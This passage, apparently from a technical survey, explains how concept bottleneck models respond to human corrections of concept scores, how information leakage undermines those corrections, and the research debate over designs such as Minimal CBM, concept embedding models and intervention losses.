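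For example, the tanager in the shade scored 0.9 for "red body" but only 0.4 for "black wings", so the model gave it a 0.40 probability of being a Scarlet Tanager. A user sees that the wings are black and changes the 0.4 to 1. The model then reruns only the final predictor. Scarlet now scores 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 and Summer 0.9 − 2 + 2 = 0.9, which raises the probability of Scarlet to 0.88. The correction doesn't change the encoder, so the model may make the same mistake on the next shaded bird.

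Replacing a concept's score with 0 or 1 works if the final predictor takes scores between 0 and 1. But the sequential and joint bird models use raw scores, which have no upper or lower limit. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so entering 0 would not mark a concept as absent. For these models, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's raw scores on the training images if the concept was present, and the 5th percentile if it was absent.

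Suppose Scarlet Tanager's lead over Summer Tanager is twice the raw wing score plus 0.5, and the two percentiles are −4 and 3. For a Summer Tanager, whose wings are red, entering 0 for "black wings" gives Scarlet a lead of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. Entering the lower percentile, −4, gives it a lead of −7.5 and a probability below 0.001.

### Corrections on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested corrections with a simulated user, who always knows the true value of a concept, rather than with people. On the knee X-rays, they corrected the ten concepts in a fixed order chosen on validation data. The first two corrections cut the RMSE of the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, but corrections slightly raised the error of the joint model with λ = 0.01.

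The independent model was slightly less accurate than the sequential and joint models before any correction, but more accurate after all ten corrections. Its final predictor was trained on true concept values, which are the kind of input that corrections provide. The other two models' final predictors were trained on predicted scores, which follow a different distribution.

In the earlier example of leakage, this mismatch can make a correct edit lead to a wrong prediction. The final predictor told the species apart by their "red body" scores, which were 0.99 for Scarlet Tanagers and 0.90 for Summer Tanagers. If a user correctly confirms that a Summer Tanager has a red body, the score changes from 0.90 to 1, and the model predicts Scarlet Tanager with near certainty.

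Mismatch doesn't explain all the differences in how much corrections help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer final predictor for knee grades with a linear layer, corrections helped less, even in the independent model. They had no explanation for this. Perhaps the grade isn't a linear function of the signs, which may matter little while the concept scores are noisy and more once corrections make them exact.

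On CUB, the simulated user corrected related concepts as a group, since a person who looks at a wing can tell at once whether it is black, red or any other colour. It did not correct a concept if the relevant part of the bird wasn't visible. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after the user had corrected several groups, partly because it chose them in random order. The independent model again gained most. Koh and colleagues suspect that the percentiles partly explain the smaller gains of the other models. A joint model whose final predictor took scores between 0 and 1 as input responded better to corrections.

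These results depend on a simulated user who never makes a mistake. The corrections on CUB came from species-level labels, so if those labels give Scarlet Tanagers a red body, the simulated user would wrongly change a yellowish female's body color to red. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic for these reasons. They are more hopeful about the knee results, where most of the true values came from a single radiologist instead of a panel. This suggests that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they say that only careful human studies could show it.

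### Which concept to correct first

Nobody will check 112 concepts for every photograph, so the order matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing the next concept. The simplest picks the concept whose score is closest to 0.5. Another estimates how much a correction would change the class probabilities:

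$$s_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{i=0} \,\|\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{i=1} \,\|\, \hat y)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the current set of class probabilities, and $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ are the probabilities after setting concept *i* to 0 or 1. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ.

Suppose the shade also lowers the tanager's "red body" score to 0.5, while "black wings" stays at 0.4. Under the uncertainty rule, the first question is about the body, although redness can't separate the two species. The second rule gives the body a value of 0 and the wings 0.32, so the first question is about the wings.

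On CUB, halving the task error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 in order of uncertainty. When Shin and colleagues corrected whole groups of related concepts, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin diseases, the expected-change rule did best, but its advantage over random order was smaller. For 112 concepts, this rule requires 226 runs of the final predictor, which still take little time compared with an expert's work. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images also worked better than giving every image the same number, because difficult images could then receive more corrections.

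On SkinCon, correcting concepts raised the average task error of models trained sequentially or jointly, whichever rule was used to order the corrections. Shin and colleagues suspect that the limited concept set and leakage caused this. They report that about 29% of the skin images were still misclassified after all the concepts had been corrected, compared with none of the bird images.

The perfect result on birds is weak evidence of what a person could achieve, because correcting every concept to its species-level label effectively tells the model the species. A user who reports only what is visible would give corrections closer to the per-image labels, from which far fewer birds can be identified.

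Shin and colleagues found two further ways in which such labels distort corrections. The first comes from setting a concept to zero when its part of the bird isn't visible, as some researchers do. A Black Tern with hidden wings is then labelled as having no black wings. This practice raised the task error more than sevenfold on photographs where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Knab and colleagues argue more generally that a concept score of zero can mean weak evidence, a definite absence or a missing observation, and that most models can't distinguish between these.

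The second problem affects unusual members of a class. Most Black Terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. Because they are all labelled black at the species level, a correction helps the model recognise a white-bellied tern only if the user falsely enters black, and correctly entering white makes the prediction worse.

### Corrections that update related concepts

A standard bottleneck model treats each correction separately. If a user tells it that a warbler is mainly yellow, its score for "yellow crown" stays where it was, even though the two usually go together. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let one correction update the others. For each photograph, their network predicts an average raw score $\mu_i$ for every concept and a covariance $\Sigma_{ij}$ for every pair, which describes how the two scores vary together.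 If a user corrects concept *i* to the raw score $\eta'_i$, the average for concept *j* becomes

$$\bar\mu_j = \mu_j + \frac{\Sigma_{ij}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\,(\eta'_i - \mu_i)$$

The size of the update depends on how far the correction moves the first score, so the choice of $\eta'_i$ matters more than in a standard model. Koh and colleagues' percentiles can move that score in the wrong direction. If the model already gives "mainly yellow" a raw score of 4 and the 95th percentile is 3, a user who confirms the colour lowers the score by 1, and the scores of all positively related concepts fall too.

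Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose the score that makes the user's answer most likely, within a confidence region around the model's own prediction. For a single concept and a 95% region, the score moves 1.96 standard deviations toward the user's answer. Suppose "mainly yellow" has an average raw score of −1 and "yellow crown" −0.5, both with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. If the user says the bird is mainly yellow, the first score rises to 0.96. The second rises by 0.8 × 1.96 to 1.07, which raises the probability of a yellow crown from 0.38 to 0.74 without the user having to check the crown.

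They report that corrections became significantly more effective on artificial data and on photographs. But the update relies on which concepts usually occur together. A male American Goldfinch is yellow with a black cap, so correctly marking its body as yellow would move the crown score in the wrong direction, and the user would then have to correct that too. On CUB, the species-level labels also make concepts look more tightly linked than they are in individual birds.

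Other methods also spread a correction from one concept to others. Singhi and colleagues proposed concept realignment in 2024, which, according to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), adds a neural network that learns to update all the concepts after a person corrects one. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists two more approaches: models that score how well an image, its concepts and its class fit together, and models with explicit causal links between concepts. A method by Steinmann and colleagues instead saves effort across images by storing past corrections and reapplying them to similar cases.

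### Experts who are wrong or unsure

Suppose a model gets a concept right in 97% of photographs and a person gets it right in 90%. If the person replaces every score, the error rate rises from 3% to 10%. If the person is asked only about photographs where the model is right 60% of the time, the error rate on those falls from 40% to 10%. Asking people only about concepts the model is uncertain of therefore saves time and limits the damage from human mistakes. The 10% figure is likely too low for these photographs, though, because a bird in deep shade, for example, is hard for people to judge too.

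Models that respond strongly to correct concept values also tend to respond strongly to wrong ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared models by how cleanly their internal features were divided among the concepts. Models with cleaner divisions gained more from correct interventions and lost more from incorrect ones. When all the corrections were wrong, a model called LDCBM lost more accuracy than a concept embedding model. A large drop suggests that the prediction depends on the concepts, but it also means that a doctor's mistaken corrections can do more harm.

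A person who isn't sure could enter a probability instead of a yes or no. In the tanager example, entering 0.7 for "black wings" gives Scarlet a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.88 for a definite yes. In 2023, Collins and colleagues studied interventions that account for people's uncertainty. However, the final predictor of an independent model is trained only on zeros and ones, which doesn't ensure that it handles a value like 0.7 sensibly.

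A model can also learn when to ask an expert about a concept. In principle, it should ask when the expert's chance of error, plus a penalty for asking, is lower than its own chance of error. If the expert has a 10% chance of error and the penalty is 5 percentage points, the model should ask when its own chance of error is 40%, but not when it is 12%. To learn this, the model needs examples of the expert's actual judgements, including mistakes, and labels that show which judgements were wrong. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2026 method by Pugnana and colleagues that defers individual concepts to experts.

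An earlier design, from *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022), withholds its explanation without consulting a person. It gives a bottleneck model a second output that predicts the class directly. If the highest concept probability is below 0.75, the model uses this output and gives no explanation. The rule suits the paper's datasets, in which exactly one concept is true of each image, such as which digit it shows. With several concepts per image, it would miss uncertainty about important ones. For example, a tanager image with a probability of 0.99 for "red body" and 0.5 for "black wings" would pass, even though "black wings" decides the species and is as likely to be false as true.

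### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested concept explanations on 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at photographs of scenes and ticked which concepts on a list were present. The screen showed explanations for four scene classes, with scores that changed as they ticked concepts, and they had to say which class a trained network had predicted. Three groups worked with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively, and a fourth saw ten example images for each class instead.

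| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Agreement with the network's class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more of what was there. The last column shows little advantage over example images. Individual results had standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. If the four groups were about the same size, the 4.8-point difference between 64.8% and 60.0% has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily explain it.

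For the concept groups, the last column also comes close to a test of human corrections. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated it by using the concepts each participant had ticked to find the class with the highest explanation score. They used only photographs for which the true concept labels lead to the network's class, so a participant who made no mistakes would have scored 100%. Mistakes about concepts alone lowered the result to about 64%. Experts would presumably do better on concepts from their own field, but the gap is a reason not to assume that human corrections would work as well as simulated ones.

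Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked participants to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and told them how often each explanation matched the network's predictions. 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. The paper therefore recommends at most 32, far fewer than the 112 in the usual bird model. This limit partly reflects personal preference, and developers looking for faults might accept a longer list. A model can also have many concepts but show a user only a few, for example by using a rule to choose which one the user should correct.

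A short list of concepts helps only if classifiers can recognise those concepts reliably. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well classifiers recognised concepts and classes, using average precision, which is high when images that contain something rank above those that don't. They adjusted the scores so that rare and common concepts could be compared. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection of labelled images often used to explain scene classifiers, and 37.5% for the scene classes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five main concepts in its explanation, which ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

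If a network recognises bathrooms more easily than toilets, it probably does not recognise a bathroom by first finding the toilet. But the comparison is biased towards the classes, because the class figures come from networks trained to recognise those classes, while the concept figures come from linear classifiers on the features of a network trained on ImageNet. A network trained on concept labels might recognise the concepts better.

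### Do concept scores improve people's decisions?

Being able to guess what a network predicted does not ensure that a person can make good decisions with its help. A doctor could understand a model perfectly and still follow it when it is wrong. In their May 2026 survey, Knab and colleagues report that evaluations of interventions with real users are still scarce. The user studies they found often test whether concept names are meaningful to people, but rarely whether people can use the explanations to make decisions or find faults in a model. Claims that explanations help with finding faults are often based on simulated users. In medicine, the evidence on corrections comes largely from replaying recorded labels, as with the knee X-rays.

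Knee X-rays would suit a proper trial, because radiologists already use the concepts to assign the grade. Each radiologist would grade a different set of X-rays under each of four conditions, in random order: without the model, with its predicted grade, with the grade and its concept scores, and with concept scores they can correct. A panel that hasn't seen the model's output would supply the correct grades. The trial would mainly measure the accuracy of the radiologists' final grades, along with the time taken. It should report accuracy separately for the X-rays the model gets wrong, since convincing concept scores might make radiologists more likely to accept its mistakes.

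It also needs a condition with concept scores from a multitask network, which predicts the grade without using those scores. If radiologists do just as well with them, a list of likely signs is useful, but passing the grade through a concept layer makes no difference. The condition with editable scores would show whether being able to correct them adds anything.

The trial would need about 1,100 independent gradings per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%. Eleven radiologists grading 100 X-rays each in every condition would reach that number, but the trial would need more gradings if each radiologist's errors tend to be alike.

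## Should the concept layer carry extra information?

A classifier whose only concept is "red body" can't distinguish a male Scarlet Tanager from a male Summer Tanager unless the final predictor also receives information about the wings. Joint training tends to encode that information in the "red body" score, where users wouldn't expect it. Developers can keep it out and accept more errors, or pass it to the predictor separately from the concept score.

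A concept bottleneck's advantage over an ordinary network is that its concepts account for the prediction, and the argument against extra information is that it weakens this advantage. If the "red body" score also encodes the species, the explanation misleads its reader, and a person who corrects the score also changes information they can't see. A model without the extra information makes more mistakes, but people can trace them to a concept.

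The case for letting the concept layer carry extra information is that nobody can list in advance every concept that matters for a task, and labelling each new one costs money. A model restricted to the listed concepts may therefore be too inaccurate to use, even if its explanations are clear.

### Yes-or-no concepts

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez observe in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) that a final predictor classifies better when it learns from concept probabilities than from true concept labels. But the probabilities then represent the concepts less accurately, and correcting them works less well. Havasi et al. attribute this to an insufficient concept set and a concept predictor that isn't expressive enough.

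A *hard* bottleneck passes on only yes or no for each concept. "Red body" scores of 0.99 for Scarlet Tanagers and 0.90 for Summer Tanagers both become 1, so the final predictor can no longer use the difference. Yes-or-no answers can still leak a little information about the species if the errors depend on it. The hard model is usually less accurate, and Havasi and colleagues make two additions to recover the lost accuracy.

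For the insufficient concept set, they add a side channel. If $h$ is the list of yes-or-no concepts and $z(x)$ a few unlabelled values computed from the image, the prediction is

$$\hat y = f(h, z(x))$$

The side channel can carry the wing colour that the list omits.

For the concept predictor, they let each concept depend on the ones before it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_i p(c_i \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

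Suppose a tanager in deep shade is equally likely to be either of two species, one with black wings and a black tail and the other with red wings and a red tail. A model that predicts "black wings" and "black tail" separately gives each a probability of 0.5. It therefore assigns half of the total probability to birds with black wings and a red tail or the reverse, which matches neither species. If the tail prediction depends on the wings, the model assigns probability only to the two real combinations, and when a user confirms black wings, it also predicts a black tail.

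On hospital records and on CUB, both additions closed the accuracy gap between hard and ordinary bottleneck models, and corrections still worked. The concepts still determine the class when only dependencies are added, but a side channel lets other information affect it. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) point out that an unrestricted side channel brings back leakage along with the accuracy, and they propose three ways to reduce the leakage.

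### Penalising what the concept doesn't determine

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training requires a score to contain its concept but never requires it to contain nothing else. Their Minimal CBM adds that requirement. In principle, the penalty is on the information a score $z_j$ has about the image once the true concept is known, $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$. For yes-or-no concepts and up to constant factors, the training loss becomes

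$$L = L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j \big(z_j(x) - t(c_j)\big)^2, \qquad t(1) = 3,\ \ t(0) = -3$$

where $z_j(x)$ is the raw score before noise. For the two tanagers' raw "red body" scores of about 4.6 and 2.2, the new penalties are 2.6 and 0.6, and both vanish if every red bird gets exactly 3. The concept loss alone would never bring this about, because it always prefers 4.6 to 3.

The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each raw score. If Scarlet Tanagers averaged 3.1 and Summer Tanagers 2.9, a predictor that saw only the noisy score could guess the species correctly just 54% of the time. A person who corrects a concept can also use the targets, entering 3 or −3 instead of the percentiles that Koh and colleagues had to choose.

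To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some properties that help predict the class. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about a withheld property the scores remove beyond what the true concepts already remove. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a Minimal CBM at the strongest penalty. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects.

| Dataset | Extra information, CBM | Extra information, Minimal CBM | Task accuracy, CBM | Task accuracy, Minimal CBM |
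| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AWA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows are the best argument for strictness. In them, the concepts carry very little information about the class, yet the ordinary CBM is almost never wrong, so its concepts can't be the reason for its answers. Almudévar and colleagues therefore don't consider their model's lower accuracy a defect.

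The other rows are less favourable. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by three points, but nearly all of the extra information stayed. On Shapes3D, accuracy remained at 100% even though the weakest penalty reduced measured leakage to 2.5%, so a small measured amount can still decide every prediction.

In the same experiments, a hard model with dependencies between concepts scored only 24.2% on MPI3D, because knowing how the listed concepts go together can't replace a concept that isn't on the list.

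Corrections generally worked better in the Minimal CBM. In some tests, the ordinary CBM made more errors as the simulated user corrected more concepts. With a weak or medium penalty, the Minimal CBM gained the most, especially when only some concepts were corrected. On AWA2, where no model leaked much, the designs hardly differed.

The penalty also ties a score to its label when the label is wrong for the photograph. CUB's labels describe the species, so they can be wrong when, for example, a bird's wings are hidden.

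### Training against a leakage measure

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) puts a leakage measure directly into the training loss. Its f-CBM handles images and text together, and its measure is close to Parisini and colleagues' concepts-task leakage, the excess information that a score has about the class:

$$L_{\text{leak}} = \big(r(\hat c_i) - r(c_i)\big)^2$$

As in that measure, $r(u)$ is the share of the uncertainty about the class that *u* removes. Squaring the difference also penalises a score that carries *less* information about the class than its concept does. Training needs an estimate of the mutual information that changes smoothly with the scores, so the method puts a small bell curve around every score in the data and adds the curves up to get densities. The estimate is then

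$$\hat I(\hat c; y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log \frac{\hat p(\hat c_n \mid y_n)}{\hat p(\hat c_n)}$$

If a "red body" score near 0.99 is twice as common among Scarlet Tanagers as among all birds, each Scarlet Tanager with that score contributes log 2, or 0.69, to the sum.

The f-CBM also replaces each weight in the linear final predictor with a learned curve, a design called a Kolmogorov-Arnold network. A concept's contribution can then level off at high scores instead of growing in proportion to the score. Overly simple predictors are one cause of leakage, because the concept scores end up carrying extra information to compensate, so the more flexible curves should reduce it.

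On a set of news articles with photographs, adding the leakage loss reduced average task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.2% to 98.0%. Using curves instead of weights reduced leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error. Of the four models compared there, only the f-CBM kept improving as more concepts were corrected.

The results on birds come from 15 of CUB's 200 species:

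| Model | Accuracy, smaller CLIP | Task leakage | Accuracy, larger CLIP | Task leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network without concepts | 91.3% | – | 95.8% | – |
| Independent CBM | 66.2% | 0.032 | 72.3% | 0.025 |
| f-CBM | 79.3% | 0.026 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

With the larger encoder, the f-CBM leaked more than the independent model, although the paper claims that the f-CBM has a large advantage on leakage for every dataset and encoder. These models also received a written description of each bird, generated by a program from the attribute labels, so their accuracies are weak evidence of how well they recognise birds from photographs.

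The loss also treats each concept separately, so it can miss information that two scores carry only in combination. For instance, if two scores deviate in the same direction for Scarlet Tanagers and in opposite directions for Summer Tanagers, the pair can reveal the species even when neither score does so alone. A model trained to lower the measure could learn such a pattern. The better performance under corrections is therefore more convincing than the low leakage figures, which are calculated with nearly the same formula that training minimised.

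### Giving the extra information a place

The simplest way to let the concept layer carry extra information is to add unlabelled units to it, as the hybrid model does. Post-hoc CBM has a similar variant. It first trains the concept-based classifier, then fits a second linear classifier on the image embedding to correct the first one's errors, and adds the two sets of class scores.

Both raise accuracy when concepts are missing, but the final predictor can come to rely on the extra information instead of the concepts. If the unlabelled units are enough to identify the species, the predictor may not use the "black wings" score, and correcting that score then changes nothing. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) reports that hybrid models respond poorly to corrections.

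Their concept embedding model (CEM) spreads the extra capacity over the concepts. From each image it computes two vectors per concept, $\hat c_i^+$ for "present" and $\hat c_i^-$ for "absent". A small scoring function looks at both vectors and predicts the probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors in that proportion:

$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\,\hat c_i^+ + (1 - \hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^-$$

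Suppose the "black wings" vectors for a shaded Scarlet Tanager are (2, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), and the predicted probability is 0.4. The mixture is (0.2, 0.5). If a person sees that the wings are black and sets the probability to 1, the vector becomes (2, 0.5). The second number doesn't change because it is the same in both vectors, so the correction preserves any information it carries about the bird.

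Training includes random corrections so that the final predictor learns to respond to them. With a fixed probability, often 0.25, the model uses a concept's true value instead of its predicted one. At that rate, it corrects about 28 of the 112 concepts in CUB each time. For each corrected concept, the class loss adjusts only the vector that matches the true value.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the CEM is about as accurate as ordinary networks or better, and that it gains more from corrections than standard bottleneck models do. But its concept layer is no longer narrow. It holds 16 numbers for each of 112 concepts, or 1,792 in total, compared with 512 in the embedding of a ResNet-18. In Almudévar and colleagues' test on MPI3D, the CEM kept more information about withheld properties than a network without concepts (43.2% against 35.0%).

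### The defence of leakage

In 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga made a general argument for this practice. He argued that if the concept set is incomplete, an accurate model *must* get information from outside it, so researchers should control leakage instead of trying to remove it. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. In these conditions, each concept's representation consists of a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction changes and a remainder $R_i$, and *R* is all the remainders together.

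$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

The subscript −*i* means all concepts except *i*. Sufficiency requires that, once the true concepts are known, the remainder adds as much information about the class as the whole image would. If "red body" is the only concept on the list, the remainder has to contain the wing colour or something equally useful.

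Localisation requires that the information a concept adds for predicting the class be in the part that corrections change. If "black wings" is on the concept list but the remainder also records the wing colour, the "black wings" part adds nothing new. The final predictor can then use the wing colour from the remainder, so correcting "black wings" may not change the prediction.

To get sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the class loss that the model would have after a person had corrected every concept:

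$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the concept layer with the true concept values filled in and the remainder unchanged. In a model without a remainder, independent training minimises this loss. He proves that minimising it maximises $I(Y; R \mid C)$, provided that corrections change only the concept part and the final predictor is flexible enough.

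There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it occurs because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the true wing colour where it is already available in a known place is easier than encoding it again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, he trained a network without any concept loss, but replaced the values of 22 units with the true values of 22 concepts when computing $L_{\text{int}}$. The network's own values for those units came to predict the concepts with an average AUROC of 80.8%.

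The main experiments use seven of CUB's 28 concept groups, which contain 22 concepts in total. Espinosa Zarlenga uses these experiments to respond to three criticisms of leakage.

Leakage can make corrections unreliable, as critics say, but it doesn't have to. In his tests, CEMs and hybrids with few extra units responded to corrections about as well as an independent CBM, or better. Other leaky models, including a hybrid with 500 extra units, hardly responded until they were trained with $L_{\text{int}}$.

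On the charge that leaky models are uninterpretable, he replies that critics rarely define the word, so nobody can test the claim. By the usual measures, the large hybrid trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ does well:

| Measure | Independent CBM | Hybrid with 500 extra units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept AUROC | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Task accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Overlap with an independent CBM's five largest weights per species | 4.45 of 5 | 4.31 of 5 |

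(The 4.45 compares two independent models that started from different random weights.) Without $L_{\text{int}}$, the hybrid's overlap was only 2.01.

The overlap shows that the hybrid gives its concepts similar importance relative to one another, but not how much of the decision comes from the concepts. For example, if five concepts contribute 1 each to a class score and 500 extra units contribute 0.02 each, the concepts add 5 and the extra units add 10, although none of the extra units would appear among the five largest weights. The accuracies suggest that the extra units matter a great deal, because the hybrid is right and the independent model wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs.

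Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a strict model can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. That seems mistaken, because the concepts fully determine what a strict model predicts, even when the prediction is wrong. They fail to explain the image's actual class. His claim that a partial explanation can still be useful is more convincing, since experts often give partial explanations too.

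Some critics worry about safety because the extra information may include shortcuts, such as a background that happens to appear with a species. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the concern but considers it a problem of neural networks in general. That reply is partly fair, but an unlabelled channel lets the background affect the prediction without passing through the part of the model that people can inspect. In his tests on SUN, a dataset of scenes with about 20 photographs per class, he randomly switched off 75% of the extra units during training to keep them from memorising the photographs.

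He reports the same pattern on other datasets, except on AWA2 with only nine of 85 concepts. There, some joint models without a separate remainder became more accurate than the independent model, then lost accuracy as concepts were corrected. Their extra information was in the concept scores, and each correction overwrote some of it.

### When a correct correction does harm

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed that the two conditions don't make corrections safe. The basic problem appears in a predictor that adds a concept score and a residual, an extra number from the image. If the right answer is 1, the score is 0 and the residual is 1, the model answers correctly even though the concept is wrong. If a person then corrects the score to 1, the model answers 2, because it still adds the residual that had made up for the wrong score.

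Their theorem says that such harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as anyone likes. The proof uses a known concept *C* and a missing one *U*, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The quantity to predict is $Y = C + bU$ for some number *b* above 1. The predicted concept $\hat C$ is wrong with probability *p*, and the residual *Z* is 1 exactly when $\hat C$ and *U* differ. The final predictor recovers *U* by comparing the two:

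$$f(c, z) = c + b\,(c \oplus z)$$

where $c \oplus z$ is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they agree.

If *b* = 10 and both true concepts equal 1, the right answer is 11. If the model wrongly predicts 0 for the known concept, the residual is 1 and the model outputs 0 + 10 = 10, which is off by 1. When a person then corrects the concept to 1, it agrees with the residual, so the predictor computes the missing concept as 0 and the model outputs 1, which is off by 10.

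Corrections raise the average squared error from *p* to $b^2p$. With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 10, it rises from 0.01 to 1, while the shortfall in sufficiency is only 0.08 bits. Reducing *p* brings the model closer to sufficiency, but the harm stays as large if *b* increases to compensate.

Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the representation can guarantee useful corrections, because they also depend on the final predictor. The theorem shows how badly corrections can go. $L_{\text{int}}$ would penalise this model, so the theorem isn't an argument against it. When there is only one known concept, correcting it corrects all the known concepts, and a residual that recorded *U* would bring $L_{\text{int}}$ to zero.

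With more concepts, $L_{\text{int}}$ has a blind spot. Suppose a predictor adds two concept scores, whose true values are 1 and 0, and the model has them the wrong way round. The sum is 1, which is right. Correcting only the first score gives 2, and correcting the second as well gives 1 again. $L_{\text{int}}$ checks only the final state, but a person with 112 concepts in front of them will stop long before that. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a loss for steps that make things worse:

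$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the class loss after correcting the set of concepts *S*, and *i* is the next concept to correct. With squared error, the two steps in the example have penalties of 1 and 0. Training uses a few such steps, sampled at random. This loss adjusts only the residual and the final predictor, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by distorting the concept scores.

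The first tests of the losses used artificial data with five known concepts and two to 15 missing ones, so all 120 orders of correction could be checked. Without either loss, 84% of the orders included a harmful step or state. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ to $L_{\text{int}}$ cut the greatest harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%. Alone, $L_{\text{mono}}$ was less effective than $L_{\text{int}}$ at preventing harm once all concepts were corrected.

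For CUB, they drew 80 sets of 50 concepts and trained a hybrid model on each set in three ways. For each model, they sampled 512 orders in which to correct the concepts. They measured harm as the increase in class loss, averaged over the test photographs.

- With neither loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the class loss by 0.0198. Harm was greater when the concepts left more of the species unexplained.
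- With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all of them lowered the loss by 0.0019. But 91.2% of the orders passed through a state that was worse than no correction, and the greatest harm along the way averaged 0.0054.
- With both losses, 51.4% of the orders did so, and the greatest harm averaged 0.0004.

Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78% throughout. The mean squared concept error rose from 0.141 with neither loss to 0.156 with $L_{\text{int}}$ alone and 0.146 with both, so the protection makes concept predictions somewhat less accurate.

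These harms are small. A rise of 0.0054 in the loss corresponds to a drop of about half a percent in the probability of the right species, for example from 0.800 to 0.796. Verghese and colleagues also count a state as harmful if the loss rises by more than a hundred-millionth, so the 91.2% includes many trivial cases. But averages over 2,374 photographs can hide large harms to individual photographs, which matter because a person corrects one photograph at a time.

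The benefits are just as small. In the model trained with $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts improved the loss by only 0.0019. If a model's predictions did not depend on its concepts at all, corrections would never do harm under this definition, and $L_{\text{mono}}$ would be zero. Low harm is therefore useful only if corrections also help.

Corrections helped much more in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments on the same birds, probably in part because he used species-level labels, which give clues to the species, rather than the noisier labels for individual photographs that Verghese and colleagues used. Verghese and colleagues also used a different encoder, a CLIP vision transformer.

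### A shared design and an open dispute

The two sides have moved towards the same design. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate variable for class information that the concepts miss, so that the concept scores don't have to carry it. Localisation requires much the same separation. Both sides accept that a strict model loses accuracy when concepts are missing, and that when concept scores carry hidden information, correcting a wrong score can make the prediction worse.

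They still disagree about whether concept scores explain enough when an unnamed channel carries the rest of the information. A version of Koh and colleagues' TravelingBirds experiment, which reshuffles the backgrounds between training and test, could settle this. Researchers would train a Minimal CBM and a second model with the same encoder and labels for individual photographs. The second model would have the same clean concept scores plus a separate channel, and would be trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$.

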